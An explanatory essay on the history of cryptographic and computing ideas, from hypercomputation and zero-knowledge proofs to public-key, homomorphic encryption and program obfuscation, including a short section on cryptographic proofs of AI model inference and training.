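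Cryptographers still use the random oracle model. The security argument for ML-DSA, a signature scheme that the US standards agency NIST adopted in 2024, treats a hash function as a random oracle. In *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms*, Ngo and Kim (2026) design certificates that let users check a learning algorithm's result with much less data than running the algorithm takes. Their proof needs no random oracle for algorithms that make no random choices, but their theorem for a class of randomised algorithms explicitly assumes one. In 2025 and 2026, cryptographers generally accept a proof that assumes a random oracle as good evidence that a design has no structural flaw, though they prefer a proof without one when it is practical.

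### Trying to build one

A smaller group of researchers took the oracle more literally. The philosopher Jack Copeland gave the name *hypercomputation* to computing what no Turing machine can compute, and argued that it might be physically possible. He read Turing's 1936 analysis as covering what a human clerk can work out by following rules with pencil and paper, which left open what other physical processes might do. He read the 1939 paper as describing a new class of machines that had the oracle as a component.

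Copeland also defended the logical coherence of an accelerating Turing machine, which takes one second for its first step, half a second for the next, a quarter for the next, and so on. It would complete infinitely many steps in two seconds, so it could run any program and report whether the program had stopped. In a 1999 article, he and Diane Proudfoot imagined storing the oracle's answers as the binary digits of the charge on a capacitor, which would be measured exactly.

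The capacitor illustrates the physical limits on such proposals. Electric charge comes in whole electrons, and a coulomb is about 6 × 10¹⁸ of them, so even a perfect count would give only about 62 binary digits, enough for 62 yes-or-no answers. Someone would also have to know those answers already to set the charge.

Copeland's reading of Turing is doubtful as well. Hodges (2002), in *Alan Turing*, objects that an oracle is infinitely more powerful than any modern computer, so it is nothing like an elementary component of one. He argues that Turing introduced the oracle to explore what purely mechanical processes cannot do. Turing's remark that the oracle "cannot be a machine" supports Hodges.

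The logician Martin Davis was the movement's most persistent critic. In March 2004 he debated it on a mailing list with the philosopher Toby Ord, who proposed separating the study of mathematical models that compute more than Turing machines do from the claim that physics might allow someone to build such a device. Ord considered the mathematical study no less sound than the established theory of computability. He saw little reason to favour either side of the physical question, and compared it to asking, before general relativity, whether space was non-Euclidean.

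Davis (2004), in *reply to Toby Ord re hypercomputation*, accepted the mathematical study. He granted that the physical claim might turn out to be true, and noted that he had asked in 1958 how anyone could rule out being handed such an "oracle" one day. But he did not think the two sides had equal merit. Turing's model extends to any device that works by the laws of physics as now understood, so he thought those who expect an exception bear a heavy burden of proof. He mentioned one speculative possibility, that infinite time might pass near certain black holes in a way that a finite observer could see.

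Davis's other objection would apply even if physics allowed such a machine. People can observe only finitely many outputs, and an ordinary program with a stored list could have produced the same ones. Suppose a box is said to solve the halting problem. If its answer is that a program stops, one can confirm this by running the program until it does. If its answer is that the program never stops, running it can't confirm this, and although a mathematical proof might settle some cases, no single method of proof settles them all. Ord had already said that being unable to verify a hypercomputer would not show that none could exist. Davis agreed, but replied that it "certainly counts against its possible usefulness". Theorists who use an oracle in a proof don't face this difficulty, because they assume that its answers are correct.

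## How did zero-knowledge proofs move from rejected papers to deployed systems?

The computer scientist Robert Floyd asked whether two people who don't trust each other could play poker fairly over the telephone, and work on his question led to zero-knowledge proofs within a few years. Niels Bohr, Werner Heisenberg and some friends had already tried to play poker without cards, on a skiing holiday in 1933. Each player called out an imaginary hand, and Heisenberg reported that the game didn't work.

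### Poker by telephone

*Mental Poker* (Shamir, Rivest and Adleman, 1979) sets out the requirements for a fair game. Alice and Bob can only exchange messages, and either may cheat. Each must get a random hand and learn nothing about the other's hand except that it contains different cards. After the game, each must be able to check that the other played fairly.

They first proved that this is impossible. Suppose Alice and Bob are each dealt one card from a deck of three, and list the cards that Alice could be holding given the messages so far. If the list has only one card, Bob can work out what she has by trying every random choice she might have made. If it has all three, Bob can't hold any card that is sure to differ from hers. So the list has exactly two cards, and by the same argument Bob's list has two. Two pairs from three cards always overlap, so both players might be holding the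 same card.

They then described a method that works, using a form of encryption that lets either player remove their own encryption first when both have encrypted a card. Bob encrypts all 52 cards, shuffles them and sends them to Alice. She returns five, which he decrypts as his hand. She picks five more for herself, adds her own encryption and sends them to Bob, who removes his and sends them back for her to decrypt. After the game, both reveal their keys and check each other's moves.

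The two results are consistent because the impossibility proof assumes Bob can try every possibility, and the method assumes he doesn't have time to. Limiting the players to feasible amounts of computation changed the definition just enough that the proof no longer applied.

The method leaked information about the cards, though. The suggested encryption raises a card's number to a secret power and takes the remainder after division by a public number n. Richard Lipton noticed that this preserves squares, meaning the remainders that square numbers can leave. If n is 7, these are 1, 2 and 4 (ignoring 0). Card 2 is a square, and raising it to the power 5 gives 32, which leaves 4, another square. Card 3 is not a square, and raising it to the same power gives 243, which leaves 5, also not a square. So an opponent could tell some encrypted cards apart.

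In 1982, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali, then graduate students at Berkeley, replaced the encryption with a scheme that hid all partial information about a card. But players still had to reveal their secrets after the game, including the prime factors of the numbers they had used for encryption. That would expose even the hands they had folded. In *Zero knowledge probabilistic proof systems*, Goldwasser recalls that this raised the question of whether a player could prove she had obeyed the rules without revealing the factors.

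### Defining "learns nothing"

The obvious way to prove that a number is the product of two primes is to hand over the primes. The checker multiplies them and is convinced, but now knows the primes too.

*The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1989), the journal version of a 1985 paper, replaced the written proof with a conversation. A *verifier* with limited computing time asks a *prover* questions, some of them random, and tolerates a tiny chance of error. An interactive proof must have two properties. *Completeness* means that if the statement is true and both sides follow the rules, the verifier almost always accepts. *Soundness* means that if the statement is false, no prover, however powerful and whatever it does, has more than a negligible chance of making the verifier accept. Interactive proofs later inspired a proposal for two AI systems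 to debate before a human judge.

A proof of a true statement is *zero-knowledge* if the verifier learns nothing from it except that the statement is true, even by breaking the rules. Goldwasser and colleagues defined this by requiring a *simulator* for every efficient verifier, including dishonest ones, rather than by listing everything the prover must keep secret. A simulator is an efficient program that, without the prover or the secret, produces conversations that no efficient test can tell from real ones. The verifier could have run this program alone, so they can't have learned anything from the real conversation except that the statement is true.

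### One round with small numbers

Suppose everyone knows the numbers N = 77 and y = 23. The prover claims that 23 is a square modulo 77, meaning that some square leaves remainder 23 when divided by 77. Her secret is x = 10, which works because 10² = 100 = 77 + 23.

1. She picks a random number r, say 5, and sends z = r² mod N, which is 25.
2. The verifier flips a coin. On heads he asks for a square root of z, and on tails for a square root of z × y.
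3. On heads she reveals 5, and he checks that 5² = 25. On tails she reveals r × x = 50. He finds that 50² = 2,500 leaves remainder 36, and that 25 × 23 = 575 also leaves 36.

The protocol is sound because a prover who can answer both questions can divide one answer by the other to get a square root of y. In the example, 50 divided by 5 gives 10. If y has no square root, at least one of the questions has no answer, so the prover fails at least half the time. Over 20 rounds with fresh random numbers, a cheating prover passes every round with probability at most 1 in 2²⁰ (1,048,576). An honest prover must never use the same r twice, or the verifier could collect both answers and divide them to find the square root.

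Someone who doesn't know x can simulate a round by choosing the coin flip and the answer first. If the coin is tails and the answer is 8, whose square is 64, the first message must be a number z for which z × 23 leaves remainder 64 when divided by 77. Dividing by 23 modulo 77 is the same as multiplying by 67, because 23 × 67 = 1,541 leaves remainder 1. So z is the remainder of 64 × 67, which is 53. The conversation "53, tails, 8" passes the check, since 53 × 23 = 1,219 leaves remainder 64.

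A dishonest verifier might look at z before choosing a question. The simulator therefore guesses the question, prepares z to match and runs the verifier's program on it. If the program asks the other question, the simulator discards the attempt and starts again. The distribution of z is the same for both guesses, so the guess is right half the time and a round takes two attempts on average.

A cheating prover can't use this trick reliably, because she has to send z before she hears the question. A recording of the conversation therefore proves nothing to a third party, who can't tell in which order someone wrote it. (With N = 77 the protocol is pointless, since anyone can factor 77 and find the square root. A real N would have hundreds of digits.)

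### Four rejections

By Goldwasser's account, conferences rejected the paper four times between 1983 and 1985, each time under a different title. The first version was "Proofs with untrusted oracles". Its abstract was mainly about ranking number-theoretic functions by difficulty, and only later mentioned a user who wants to release some information "but nothing more than strictly necessary". The second, "Interactive and minimal computations", defined a class of problems that extended NP, which connected the idea to something complexity theorists already knew. Goldwasser remembers that by the third, "The information content of proof systems", the definitions were improving and the protocol had changed a little. Charles Rackoff joined for the fourth, "The knowledge complexity of interactive proofs". The fifth added the word "systems" to that title, and a leading theory conference accepted it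 in 1985.

In *Preface to Shafi & Silvio's book*, Goldreich (2019) writes that most researchers failed to understand the work for three years. He thinks even the committee that accepted it misunderstood it, since they put it in a session on formal verification. He blames the novelty of the ideas, not the presentation. Goldreich worked closely with the authors, and I think he is too generous, because a reviewer of the first abstract would have had to search for the idea that made the paper famous. In a note printed in Crépeau's *Guest Editor's Introduction* (1996), Micali recalls that in 1984 a conference accepted a paper that used a zero-knowledge proof while all conferences were still rejecting the concept itself. Perhaps reviewers found a use easier to judge than a definition.

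The definition kept changing after publication. In the 1989 version, Goldwasser and colleagues gave the dishonest verifier an extra input representing any information it already had, such as the record of earlier conversations. Without this input, they could not prove that a zero-knowledge protocol stays zero-knowledge when repeated. They considered being able to prove this a test of the definition, because "we should be able to prove those facts that intuition dictates must be true". Researchers could do this test with pencil and paper, long before anyone had an application for zero-knowledge proofs.

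According to Goldreich, it was not clear at first that zero-knowledge proofs existed, but the paper that introduced them also gave working protocols for two cases, squares and non-squares.

### From squares to all of NP

By 1985, researchers had zero-knowledge proofs for a few statements in number theory, each using a different technique. In 1986, Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson showed in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity* how to build one for every statement in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check.

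They needed only one protocol. Its subject is a network of points joined by lines, and the prover claims that she can paint every point in one of three colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour. This problem is NP-complete, meaning that an efficient program can translate any NP statement into a question about colouring some network. In each round:

- The prover shuffles the three colours at random, so that red might become blue throughout, and locks the colour of each point in its own box.
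- The verifier picks a line, and the prover opens the boxes at its two ends.
- If the colours are the same, the verifier rejects.

The verifier sees two different colours, which are random because of the shuffle, so he could have made them up himself. If no proper colouring exists, at least one line has matching ends. In a network of 100 lines, a cheating prover therefore passes a round with probability at most 99%, and passes 2,000 rounds with probability at most about two in a billion. To do this over a telephone line, the prover replaces the boxes with encryption that fixes each colour without revealing it. The result therefore assumes secure encryption exists.

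This generality made zero-knowledge proofs useful in designing other protocols. A designer could start with a protocol that was secure only if everyone followed the instructions, then require each participant to prove, with every message, that they had computed it correctly from their secret data. "I followed the instructions" is an NP statement, so a zero-knowledge proof of it always exists. Goldreich and colleagues called this translation a compiler. Micali, Goldreich and Wigderson soon used it to build secure protocols for essentially any joint computation among people who don't trust each other. This included poker, and players no longer had to reveal their keys at the end of the game.

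The general method was slow because translating a realistic computation into a colouring problem gives an enormous network, and the protocol then takes thousands of rounds. Running all the rounds at once saves time but is not always safe. Another protocol in the same paper proves that two networks are identical apart from the labels on their points. Goldreich and colleagues could not prove that this protocol stays zero-knowledge when its rounds run in parallel, and they cite later work by Goldreich and Hugo Krawczyk showing that it probably does not.

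### Removing the conversation

In 1986, Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir found a way to eliminate the verifier's messages. The verifier in the squares protocol only flips coins, so the prover can replace the coin flips with the random-looking output of a hash function.

She prepares 128 values of z, hashes them together with N and y, and reads the first 128 bits of the result as heads or tails. Then she publishes the values of z with her answers, and anyone can recompute the hash and check the answers. If she changes any z to suit the question she expects, she gets a new set of questions. She needs more than 20 rounds because she can now retry in private until she can cheat successfully. With 20 rounds she would need about a million attempts to get a hash that matched her guesses, which takes a computer seconds, but with 128 she would need about 2¹²⁸.

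If the prover also puts a message into the hash, the result is a digital signature, since only someone who knows x could have answered the questions for that message. The US signature standard ML-DSA follows the same principle. Fiat and Shamir were mainly interested in proving identity, where a computer checks that a user knows a secret without learning how to impersonate them.

The general argument that the hashed version is sound relies on the random oracle model. The 2025 attack by Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov exploits the difference between that model and a real hash function. A cheating prover writes the program whose output she is proving, so she can make the program compute the hash function, predict which question the hash will produce, and adjust its output so that a false answer passes.

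*How to prove more false statements* (Fenzi, 2026) extended the attack to systems that convert a program into equations and then prove that the equations have a solution. Variants of two well-known systems, Spartan and Aurora, are vulnerable. Fenzi also proved that a simple change helps, namely computing the first question from the finished equations instead of from the program that generates them.

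Experts disagree about how alarming this is. Fenzi describes the systems attacked in 2025 as natural and deployed. Schneier (2025), in *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, calls the circumstances "still highly contrived", but accepts that the result rules out any general proof of security for Fiat-Shamir. Both descriptions are fair, since the proof systems are real but no honest user would write such a program. The danger is greatest where strangers supply the programs, as they do on many blockchains. Ordinary bugs have also caused failures. Auditors found that one working verifier calculated its last question incorrectly, which let a malicious prover forge proofs of false statements until the developers fixed it.

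### Short proofs and digital money

A *succinct* proof is much shorter than the computation it verifies, and much faster to check. Joe Kilian showed how to build one in 1992, and Micali then removed the need for the prover and verifier to interact. zkSecurity, a security firm, treats Micali's paper as a starting point for today's systems. The prover first rewrites her proof in a redundant form, in which any false proof has errors in a large share of its positions. She then builds a hash tree by hashing the entries in pairs, hashing those hashes in pairs, and so on up to a single short value that fixes all the entries. Another hash determines which few entries she reveals, along with the hashes that connect them to the top. If each spot check catches a false proof half the time, a false proof has a 1 in 2¹²⁸ chance of passing 128 checks.

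For years, zero-knowledge proofs took too much computation to produce, and few people needed them. Digital currency created a need for them and funded work on reducing the computation. On a blockchain such as Bitcoin's, thousands of computers check every payment against a public record, so payments have little privacy and all the computers repeat the same work. A short zero-knowledge proof solves both problems, but it has to be non-interactive, because a prover can't exchange messages with thousands of verifiers, some of whom will join years later.

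Zcash, a currency launched in 2016, was based on a 2014 design called Zerocash. The payer proves that she owns some unspent coins and that the amounts balance, without revealing who paid whom or how much. Its history is also a reason for caution about trusting published proof systems. In 2018 one of Zcash's cryptographers found an error in the system it used that would have let an attacker create unlimited coins. The developers fixed the error and saw no sign that anyone had exploited it, but much of the evidence would have been hidden because Zcash conceals payment details.

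Rollups are another large use. An operator processes a batch of transactions away from the main blockchain and posts a short proof that the results are correct, so the other computers only need to check the proof. a16z crypto's *How Zero-Knowledge Proofs Were Invented* lists rollups, privacy applications and systems that verify computations without repeating them as current uses. The firm invests in blockchain companies, so it has a reason to stress the importance of these uses. In an interview on the same page, Goldwasser and her hosts discuss why many so-called "zk proofs" are not zero-knowledge. Many rollups, for example, need short proofs but don't need to keep the transactions secret.

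In 2026 zero-knowledge proofs are in routine use, though mostly around blockchains. Use elsewhere is growing, and Google began adding zero-knowledge age checks to its Wallet app in 2025. Zcash came 31 years after the first accepted paper. The theory was mostly complete by the mid-1990s, and the rest of the time went into making the proofs more efficient and finding someone who would pay for them.

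### Inspecting a warhead

Goldwasser mentions nuclear disarmament as a use "very different from what we anticipated". Under a disarmament treaty, a country might have to show inspectors that an object is a real warhead without revealing its design.

In 2014, Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way for an inspector to check that a nuclear warhead is genuine without learning its design. The host country fires neutrons through the object at a grid of detectors. Suppose that 600 neutrons would reach one detector through a genuine warhead. The host secretly loads that detector with 400 counts beforehand, and loads each of the others with enough to bring its expected total to 1,000. A genuine warhead then gives about 1,000 everywhere. The inspector could have predicted that without measuring anything, so the result reveals nothing about the design. A fake of a different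 shape or material gives uneven totals.

The host might load the detectors to suit a fake warhead. To prevent this, the host prepares several sets that are supposed to be identical, and the inspector chooses at random which set to use on the object and which to use on a warhead known to be genuine, perhaps one taken from a deployed missile. A set loaded for the fake would give the wrong totals if the inspector used it on the genuine warhead.

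In 2016 a Princeton-led team tested zero-knowledge warhead verification on blocks of steel and aluminium. No arms control treaty has used it. The inspector also needs at least one warhead that is certainly genuine, which cryptography can't provide.

### Proving claims about AI models

An AI company can claim that a model passed a safety test, or that its customers are using the model it tested. Outsiders usually have to take its word, because the company keeps the model's weights (the numbers set by training) secret. In principle, the company could commit to the weights, as the prover in the colouring protocol commits to her colours, and then prove facts about how the model behaves.

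The main obstacle is the amount of computation a proof requires. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) puts the overhead of a full proof at typically 1,000 times the original computation or more. It cites an earlier system, zkLLM, that takes around 15 minutes to prove that a language model with up to 13 billion weights produced a given output. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports measurements for GPT-2, a language model from 2019, on 32 processor threads. With only 16 tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one), a proof took about 104 seconds for the Small version, 222 for Medium and 526 for Large. *NanoZK* (2026) describes a way to prove each layer of a model separately, with a proof of about 6.9 kilobytes per layer. Many machines can then work at once, which shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total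 computation.

Anchuri and colleagues gave up part of the definition to cut the time needed to make a proof from minutes to milliseconds. In their protocol, the company runs the model and commits to all its intermediate values in a hash tree. The client picks one part of the output at random and traces a random path back to the input, checking each step against the correct weights. They considered checking single values at random, but found that a substituted model can usually be detected only in the later layers, so most such checks would pass.

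This weakened version is designed to detect a company that swaps in a substantially different model. Its security against cleverer cheating is a conjecture, supported by tests in which several natural attacks all failed. The opened values reveal some information about the weights, so the protocol is not zero-knowledge.

Proving how a company *trained* a model is harder, because training repeats a similar computation many times. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) narrows the problem to adjusting a finished model (fine-tuning) by changing only a small set of added weights. Each step takes about 17 seconds to prove, so 10,000 steps would take one machine about 47 hours. The final proof is 4.1 megabytes, and a laptop checks it in 181 milliseconds.

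In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the company commits to the finished weights, an auditor then chooses test questions, and the company proves what the model scored on them. Because the commitment comes first, the company can't adjust the model to suit the questions. The method doesn't prove the training steps, although "PoT" stands for "proof of training". Proofs took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, and checking took under half a second. These times cover only the operations that Liang and colleagues benchmarked, so they can't be compared directly with zkLLM's 15 minutes.

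A proof like this gives an auditor good reason to believe the score, but it doesn't show what data the company trained on. It also doesn't show that the company's customers are using the same model, which would require a further proof for each answer. And a dangerous model can still earn a genuine score if the auditor's questions don't test for the dangerous behaviour.

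## How long did other computing designs wait, and which proved impossible?

Zero-knowledge proofs had working examples from the start. Other computing designs waited from a year to several decades for a first example, and one proved impossible.

| Design | Stated | First example | What was missing | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public-key encryption | 1970 in secret, 1976 in public | 1973 in secret, 1977 in public | A calculation that only the holder of a secret can undo | Everyday use |
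| Fully homomorphic encryption (computing on encrypted data) | 1978 | 2009 | A way to remove noise | Used for simple lookups, slow for long calculations |
| Black-box obfuscation | 1976 as an idea, 2001 as a definition | None | Nothing could have supplied it | Ruled out for programs in general |
| Indistinguishability obfuscation | 2001 | Candidate in 2013, firmer construction in 2021 | New algebraic tools | Too slow to use |
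| Quantum computer | 1985 | Two-qubit machines in 1998 | A use, then error correction | Small machines, none able to break modern encryption |

Some of these dates are debatable. The quantum computer took 13 years to build if a two-qubit machine counts, but after 41 years nobody has built one that can break widely used encryption.

### Encryption without a shared secret

In the 1960s, armed forces had to deliver secret keys to everyone they wanted to exchange coded messages with. This seemed unavoidable, because if the recipient knew nothing that an eavesdropper didn't, the eavesdropper could read the message too. James Ellis, who worked at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, recalls in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that there was "no incentive to look for something so clearly impossible".

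He changed his mind after reading a 1944 Bell Telephone report on secure speech. In the report's scheme, the recipient of a call adds loud noise to the line while the sender talks. An eavesdropper hears the noise, but the recipient knows exactly what he added and can subtract it. Nobody used the scheme, which had obvious practical drawbacks, but it showed that the two sides didn't need to agree on a secret in advance if the recipient took part in the encryption.

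Ellis wondered in bed one night whether ordinary encryption could work this way, and within a few minutes he proved that in principle it could. His January 1970 report describes three enormous tables, and an eavesdropper may have copies of all three.

1. The recipient picks a random number k, looks it up in table M1 and sends the entry, x, to the sender.
2. The sender looks up x and the message p in table M2, and sends back the entry, z.
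3. The recipient looks up z and k in table M3, whose entries are arranged so that the answer is p.

If the entries of tables M1 and M2 are in random order, an eavesdropper can only search through them. For 100-bit numbers, this takes up to 2¹⁰⁰ trials, or about 10³⁰. Nobody could build tables that size, an objection Ellis himself raised in *The Possibility of Secure Non-Secret Digital Encryption*. He replied that a table only describes what a machine does, and that some machine might calculate the same entries by a short rule.

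This existence argument helped people looking for a practical scheme by ruling out any theorem that secret communication always requires a prior secret. The remaining obstacle could only be a practical one. The argument also showed that they needed an M2 that is easy to undo for someone who knows k but infeasible to undo for someone who knows only x. Ellis suggested looking for a process that can be reversed only by first reversing some other calculation. But the argument provided no evidence that a practical process existed, and he warned that the gap between showing something to be possible and doing it might be immense.

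Ellis knew little number theory and left the search for a scheme to others. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician who had recently joined GCHQ, found one in 1973. *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'* (Cocks, 1973) describes it in about a page. The recipient picks two primes P and Q and sends their product N. The sender raises the message to the power N and sends the remainder after division by N.

Suppose the primes are 3 and 5, so N is 15, and the message is 7. The sender transmits 13, the remainder when 7¹⁵ is divided by 15. The recipient uses the primes to calculate which power of 13 to take for each one. For 5 the power is 3, and 13³ leaves remainder 2 when divided by 5. For 3 the power is 1, and 13 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 3. The message must be 7, the only number below 15 that leaves both remainders. With primes of hundreds of digits, an eavesdropper who can't factor N has no known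 way to recover the message.

The scheme fits Ellis's tables exactly. The key k is the pair of primes, M1 multiplies them, and M2 raises the message to a power. Soon afterwards Malcolm Williamson, also at GCHQ, proposed a different method in *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field*. In his method, the sender and recipient each apply and then remove their own encryption.

GCHQ disclosed none of this until 1997. Meanwhile, Diffie and Hellman (1976) published their own definition of a public-key system in *New Directions in Cryptography*. It requires pairs of encryption and decryption methods that are easy to generate and use. Nobody should be able to feasibly work out the decryption method from the encryption method. They described the problem of finding such a system as "still largely open".

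Their closest example multiplies the message, written as n zeros and ones, by an n × n grid of zeros and ones. Encrypting takes about n² operations. An attacker has to invert the grid, which takes about n³ operations, only n times as many. Making the attacker do a million times as much work as the sender would require million-bit messages and a grid with a trillion entries.

Diffie and Hellman did solve the weaker problem of letting two strangers agree on a key by exchanging messages in public. Suppose everyone knows the numbers 11 and 2. Alice secretly picks 3 and sends 2³ = 8. Bob secretly picks 4 and sends 5, the remainder when 2⁴ = 16 is divided by 11. Alice cubes Bob's 5 to get 125, and Bob raises Alice's 8 to the fourth power to get 4,096. Both leave remainder 4 when divided by 11, so their key is 4.

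For 200-bit numbers they estimated that Alice and Bob would each need at most 400 multiplications for each such calculation and an eavesdropper about 10³⁰ operations. That was too optimistic, since mathematicians later found much faster attacks, and systems of this kind now use far larger numbers. (Williamson had found the same method at GCHQ.)

The full design followed within about a year. Rivest, Shamir and Adleman published the RSA system in 1977 in *A Method for Obtaining Digital Signatures and Public-key Cryptosystems*. RSA is nearly the same as Cocks's scheme, but the recipient can choose the power to which the sender raises the message.

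Two groups who didn't know of each other's work therefore went from a clear statement of the idea to a working scheme, one in three years and the other in about one. Diffie and Hellman had no existence proof like Ellis's, but their grid example similarly showed how the parts would fit together. This suggests that a precise definition helped more than the proof did. It also helped that mathematicians had studied primes for centuries, so the missing calculation was already in textbooks. Diffie and Hellman's published ideas now underlie most of the security protocols regularly used on the internet, according to the US Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*.

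### Computing on encrypted data

A year after RSA, two of its inventors, Rivest and Adleman, and their colleague Dertouzos asked whether a computer could work on data it could not read. *On Data Banks and Privacy Homomorphisms* (1978) uses the example of a small loan company that keeps its records on someone else's computer. If the company encrypts the records, the computer's operators can't read them, but the computer can't work out the average loan either. The company would have to fetch all the records and do the calculation itself.

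RSA already lets anyone multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them. If Alice encrypts 2 and 3 by raising each to the power e, multiplying the results gives an encryption of 6, because 2ᵉ × 3ᵉ = 6ᵉ. But RSA offers no way to add encrypted numbers. A scheme that can both add and multiply can in principle compute anything, because any program can be broken down into additions and multiplications of single bits.

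Rivest and his co-workers also found that encryption can't hide a number from a computer that can encrypt numbers of its choice and determine which of two encrypted numbers is larger. The computer can compare an encrypted loan with encryptions of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on until it passes the loan's value, then narrow the range. Later schemes avoid this attack because the result of a comparison is itself encrypted.

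Rivest and his coauthors offered several sample schemes but had little confidence in any of them. In the discussion printed with the paper, Michael Rabin noted that an attacker might know some of the data, such as his own bank balance. Rivest replied that he did not consider any of the systems "very satisfactory for precisely those kinds of reasons". Brickell and Yacobi, in *On Privacy Homomorphisms*, later broke four of the schemes that allowed addition, two of them using only encrypted data. They then proposed a weakened version that only has to stay secure for a limited number of additions.

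Over the next two decades, new schemes allowed only some operations on encrypted data. The encryption scheme that Goldwasser and Micali designed for their poker game in 1982 lets anyone add encrypted bits (with 1 + 1 counting as 0). Pascal Paillier's scheme of 1999 adds whole numbers. A 2005 scheme by Dan Boneh, Eu-Jin Goh and Kobbi Nissim allows any number of additions and one multiplication. Each scheme was useful, for example for adding up encrypted votes, but none led step by step to unlimited multiplication.

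Craig Gentry solved the problem in 2009, using the geometry of regular grids of points called lattices. With Marten van Dijk, Shai Halevi and Vinod Vaikuntanathan, he then found a version that needs only whole numbers, which he explains in *Computing Arbitrary Functions of Encrypted Data*. The secret key is an odd number p. To encrypt a bit, Alice picks a small random number, called the *noise*, that is even for 0 and odd for 1, and adds a random multiple of p. To decrypt the result, she checks whether its distance from the nearest multiple of p is even or odd.

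Let p be 1,001. Alice encrypts 1 as 5 + 12 × 1,001 = 12,017, and 0 as 4 + 7 × 1,001 = 7,011. Their sum is 19,028, which is 9 more than a multiple of 1,001. Since 9 is odd, the sum decrypts to 1. Their product is 20 more than a multiple of 1,001, and 20 is even, so the product decrypts to 0. Anyone can add and multiply the encrypted numbers without knowing p.

But multiplication makes the noise grow. If Alice encrypts four 1s, each with noise 5, and someone multiplies them together, the noise becomes 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625. That is more than halfway to the next multiple of 1,001, so the nearest multiple is now the next one up, 376 away. Because 376 is even, Alice reads 0 when the right answer is 1. A larger p allows more multiplications in a row, but any fixed p has a limit.

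Decrypting a number and encrypting it again would reset the noise, but the computer doing the work mustn't have the key. Gentry's solution, *bootstrapping*, is to have the computer decrypt the number while everything stays encrypted:

- Alice publishes her secret key in encrypted form, locked with a second key.
- When a number gets too noisy, the computer encrypts it again with the second key, so that it is encrypted twice.
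- The computer then runs the decryption program, using the encrypted copy of Alice's first key. Decryption is a calculation like any other, so the scheme can do it on encrypted data.
- This removes the inner layer of encryption and the old noise with it. The result is the same bit, encrypted under the second key, with only the noise that the decryption program added.

This works if the scheme can run its own decryption program and then do one more addition or multiplication before the noise gets too large. Repeating the process allows calculations of any length.

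The whole-number scheme just missed that target because decryption involves dividing by p, and dividing such long numbers takes too many multiplications in a row. Gentry and his co-workers moved most of this work out of the decryption program. They published a long list of fractions, a secret few of which add up to 1/p. Whoever encrypts a message multiplies it by every fraction beforehand, so the decryption program only has to add up the results from the secret fractions. This made the scheme work, but it required another assumption, that no one can find the secret fractions.

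The definition also had to change to exclude useless solutions. Under a loose definition, a computer could "process" the loan company's data by sending it back with a note of the calculation to do, leaving the company to decrypt the data and do the work itself. Gentry rules this out by requiring that decrypting the answer take no longer than decrypting an ordinary message, however long the calculation was.

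In 2011 Gentry and Halevi needed between 30 seconds and half an hour to do one bootstrapping, depending on the size of the key. By 2016 Ilaria Chillotti and colleagues had a scheme that did it in under a tenth of a second, and later versions take about 10 milliseconds on an ordinary processor core. At that speed a core performs about 100 encrypted logic operations a second, compared with billions on ordinary data. Graphics processors and specialised chips only narrow the gap.

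Products mostly use homomorphic encryption for short calculations. Microsoft's Edge browser uses it to check saved passwords against lists of stolen ones, and since 2024 iPhones have been able to look up an unknown caller without revealing the number to the server. These lookups need only a few multiplications in a row, so they can skip bootstrapping. For many customers, a more efficient form of the limited version that existed before 2009 has been enough.

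### Programs that nobody can read

In their 1976 paper, Diffie and Hellman suggested another route to public-key encryption, based on how hard it is to work out what someone else's machine code does. The owner of a secret key would put it inside an ordinary encryption program, scramble the program until it was incomprehensible, and publish it. Everyone could then encrypt, but no one could extract the key. Diffie and Hellman called the scrambling tool a "one-way compiler", and cryptographers now call it an *obfuscator*.

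Twenty-five years passed before anyone defined what program obfuscation had to achieve. Boaz Barak and six co-authors did so in a 2001 paper, published in full as Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010), *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*. The obfuscated program must do the same job as the original and not be much longer or slower. It must also be a *virtual black box*, meaning that anything an attacker can efficiently work out from its code, the attacker could also work out just by running the program on chosen inputs and seeing the outputs.

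The same paper proved that no obfuscator can do this for every program. The proof uses two small programs built around two random 128-bit strings, a and b.

- Program C outputs b if its input is a. For any other input it outputs zeros.
- Program D takes *another program* as input and runs it on a for a limited time. D outputs 1 if the result is b, and otherwise 0.

An attacker who has the obfuscated code of both C and D can run D on C's code, and D outputs 1. Obfuscation can't prevent this, because the obfuscated C must still do what C does.

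An attacker with only black-box access can send inputs to C and D and read the outputs, but can't see the code. C returns only zeros unless the attacker guesses a, which has a chance of 1 in 2¹²⁸ per attempt. D doesn't help, because the attacker has no code for C to give it. The attacker therefore can't tell C from a program that always outputs zeros. Someone with the code can, because D gives 0 for the all-zeros program.

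Barak and colleagues combined C and D into a single program that no one can obfuscate, with a switch to select between them. Programs with a fixed input size needed extra work, because the obfuscated C might be too long for D to take as input. The researchers then constructed programs whose complete original code anyone can recover from any working version. Giving the obfuscator unlimited time or allowing it occasional mistakes doesn't help.

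Like the halting problem proof, this proof relies on feeding programs to programs, and its example is artificial. It leaves open whether particular kinds of programs can be obfuscated, and cryptographers can obfuscate very simple ones, such as a program that only checks a password. But Barak and colleagues also constructed encryption and signature schemes that are secure in normal use but impossible to obfuscate. A one-way compiler that works for every encryption program is therefore impossible, although cryptographers had developed public-key encryption another way decades earlier.

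The paper proposed a weaker replacement, *indistinguishability obfuscation*. It requires that if two programs have the same length and always give the same outputs, an attacker can't tell which of them an obfuscated program came from. One slow method is to list all programs of that length in alphabetical order and output the first one that always gives the same outputs as the original. Both originals then produce the same obfuscated program. The paper expressed only "(very slight) hope" that an efficient method existed.

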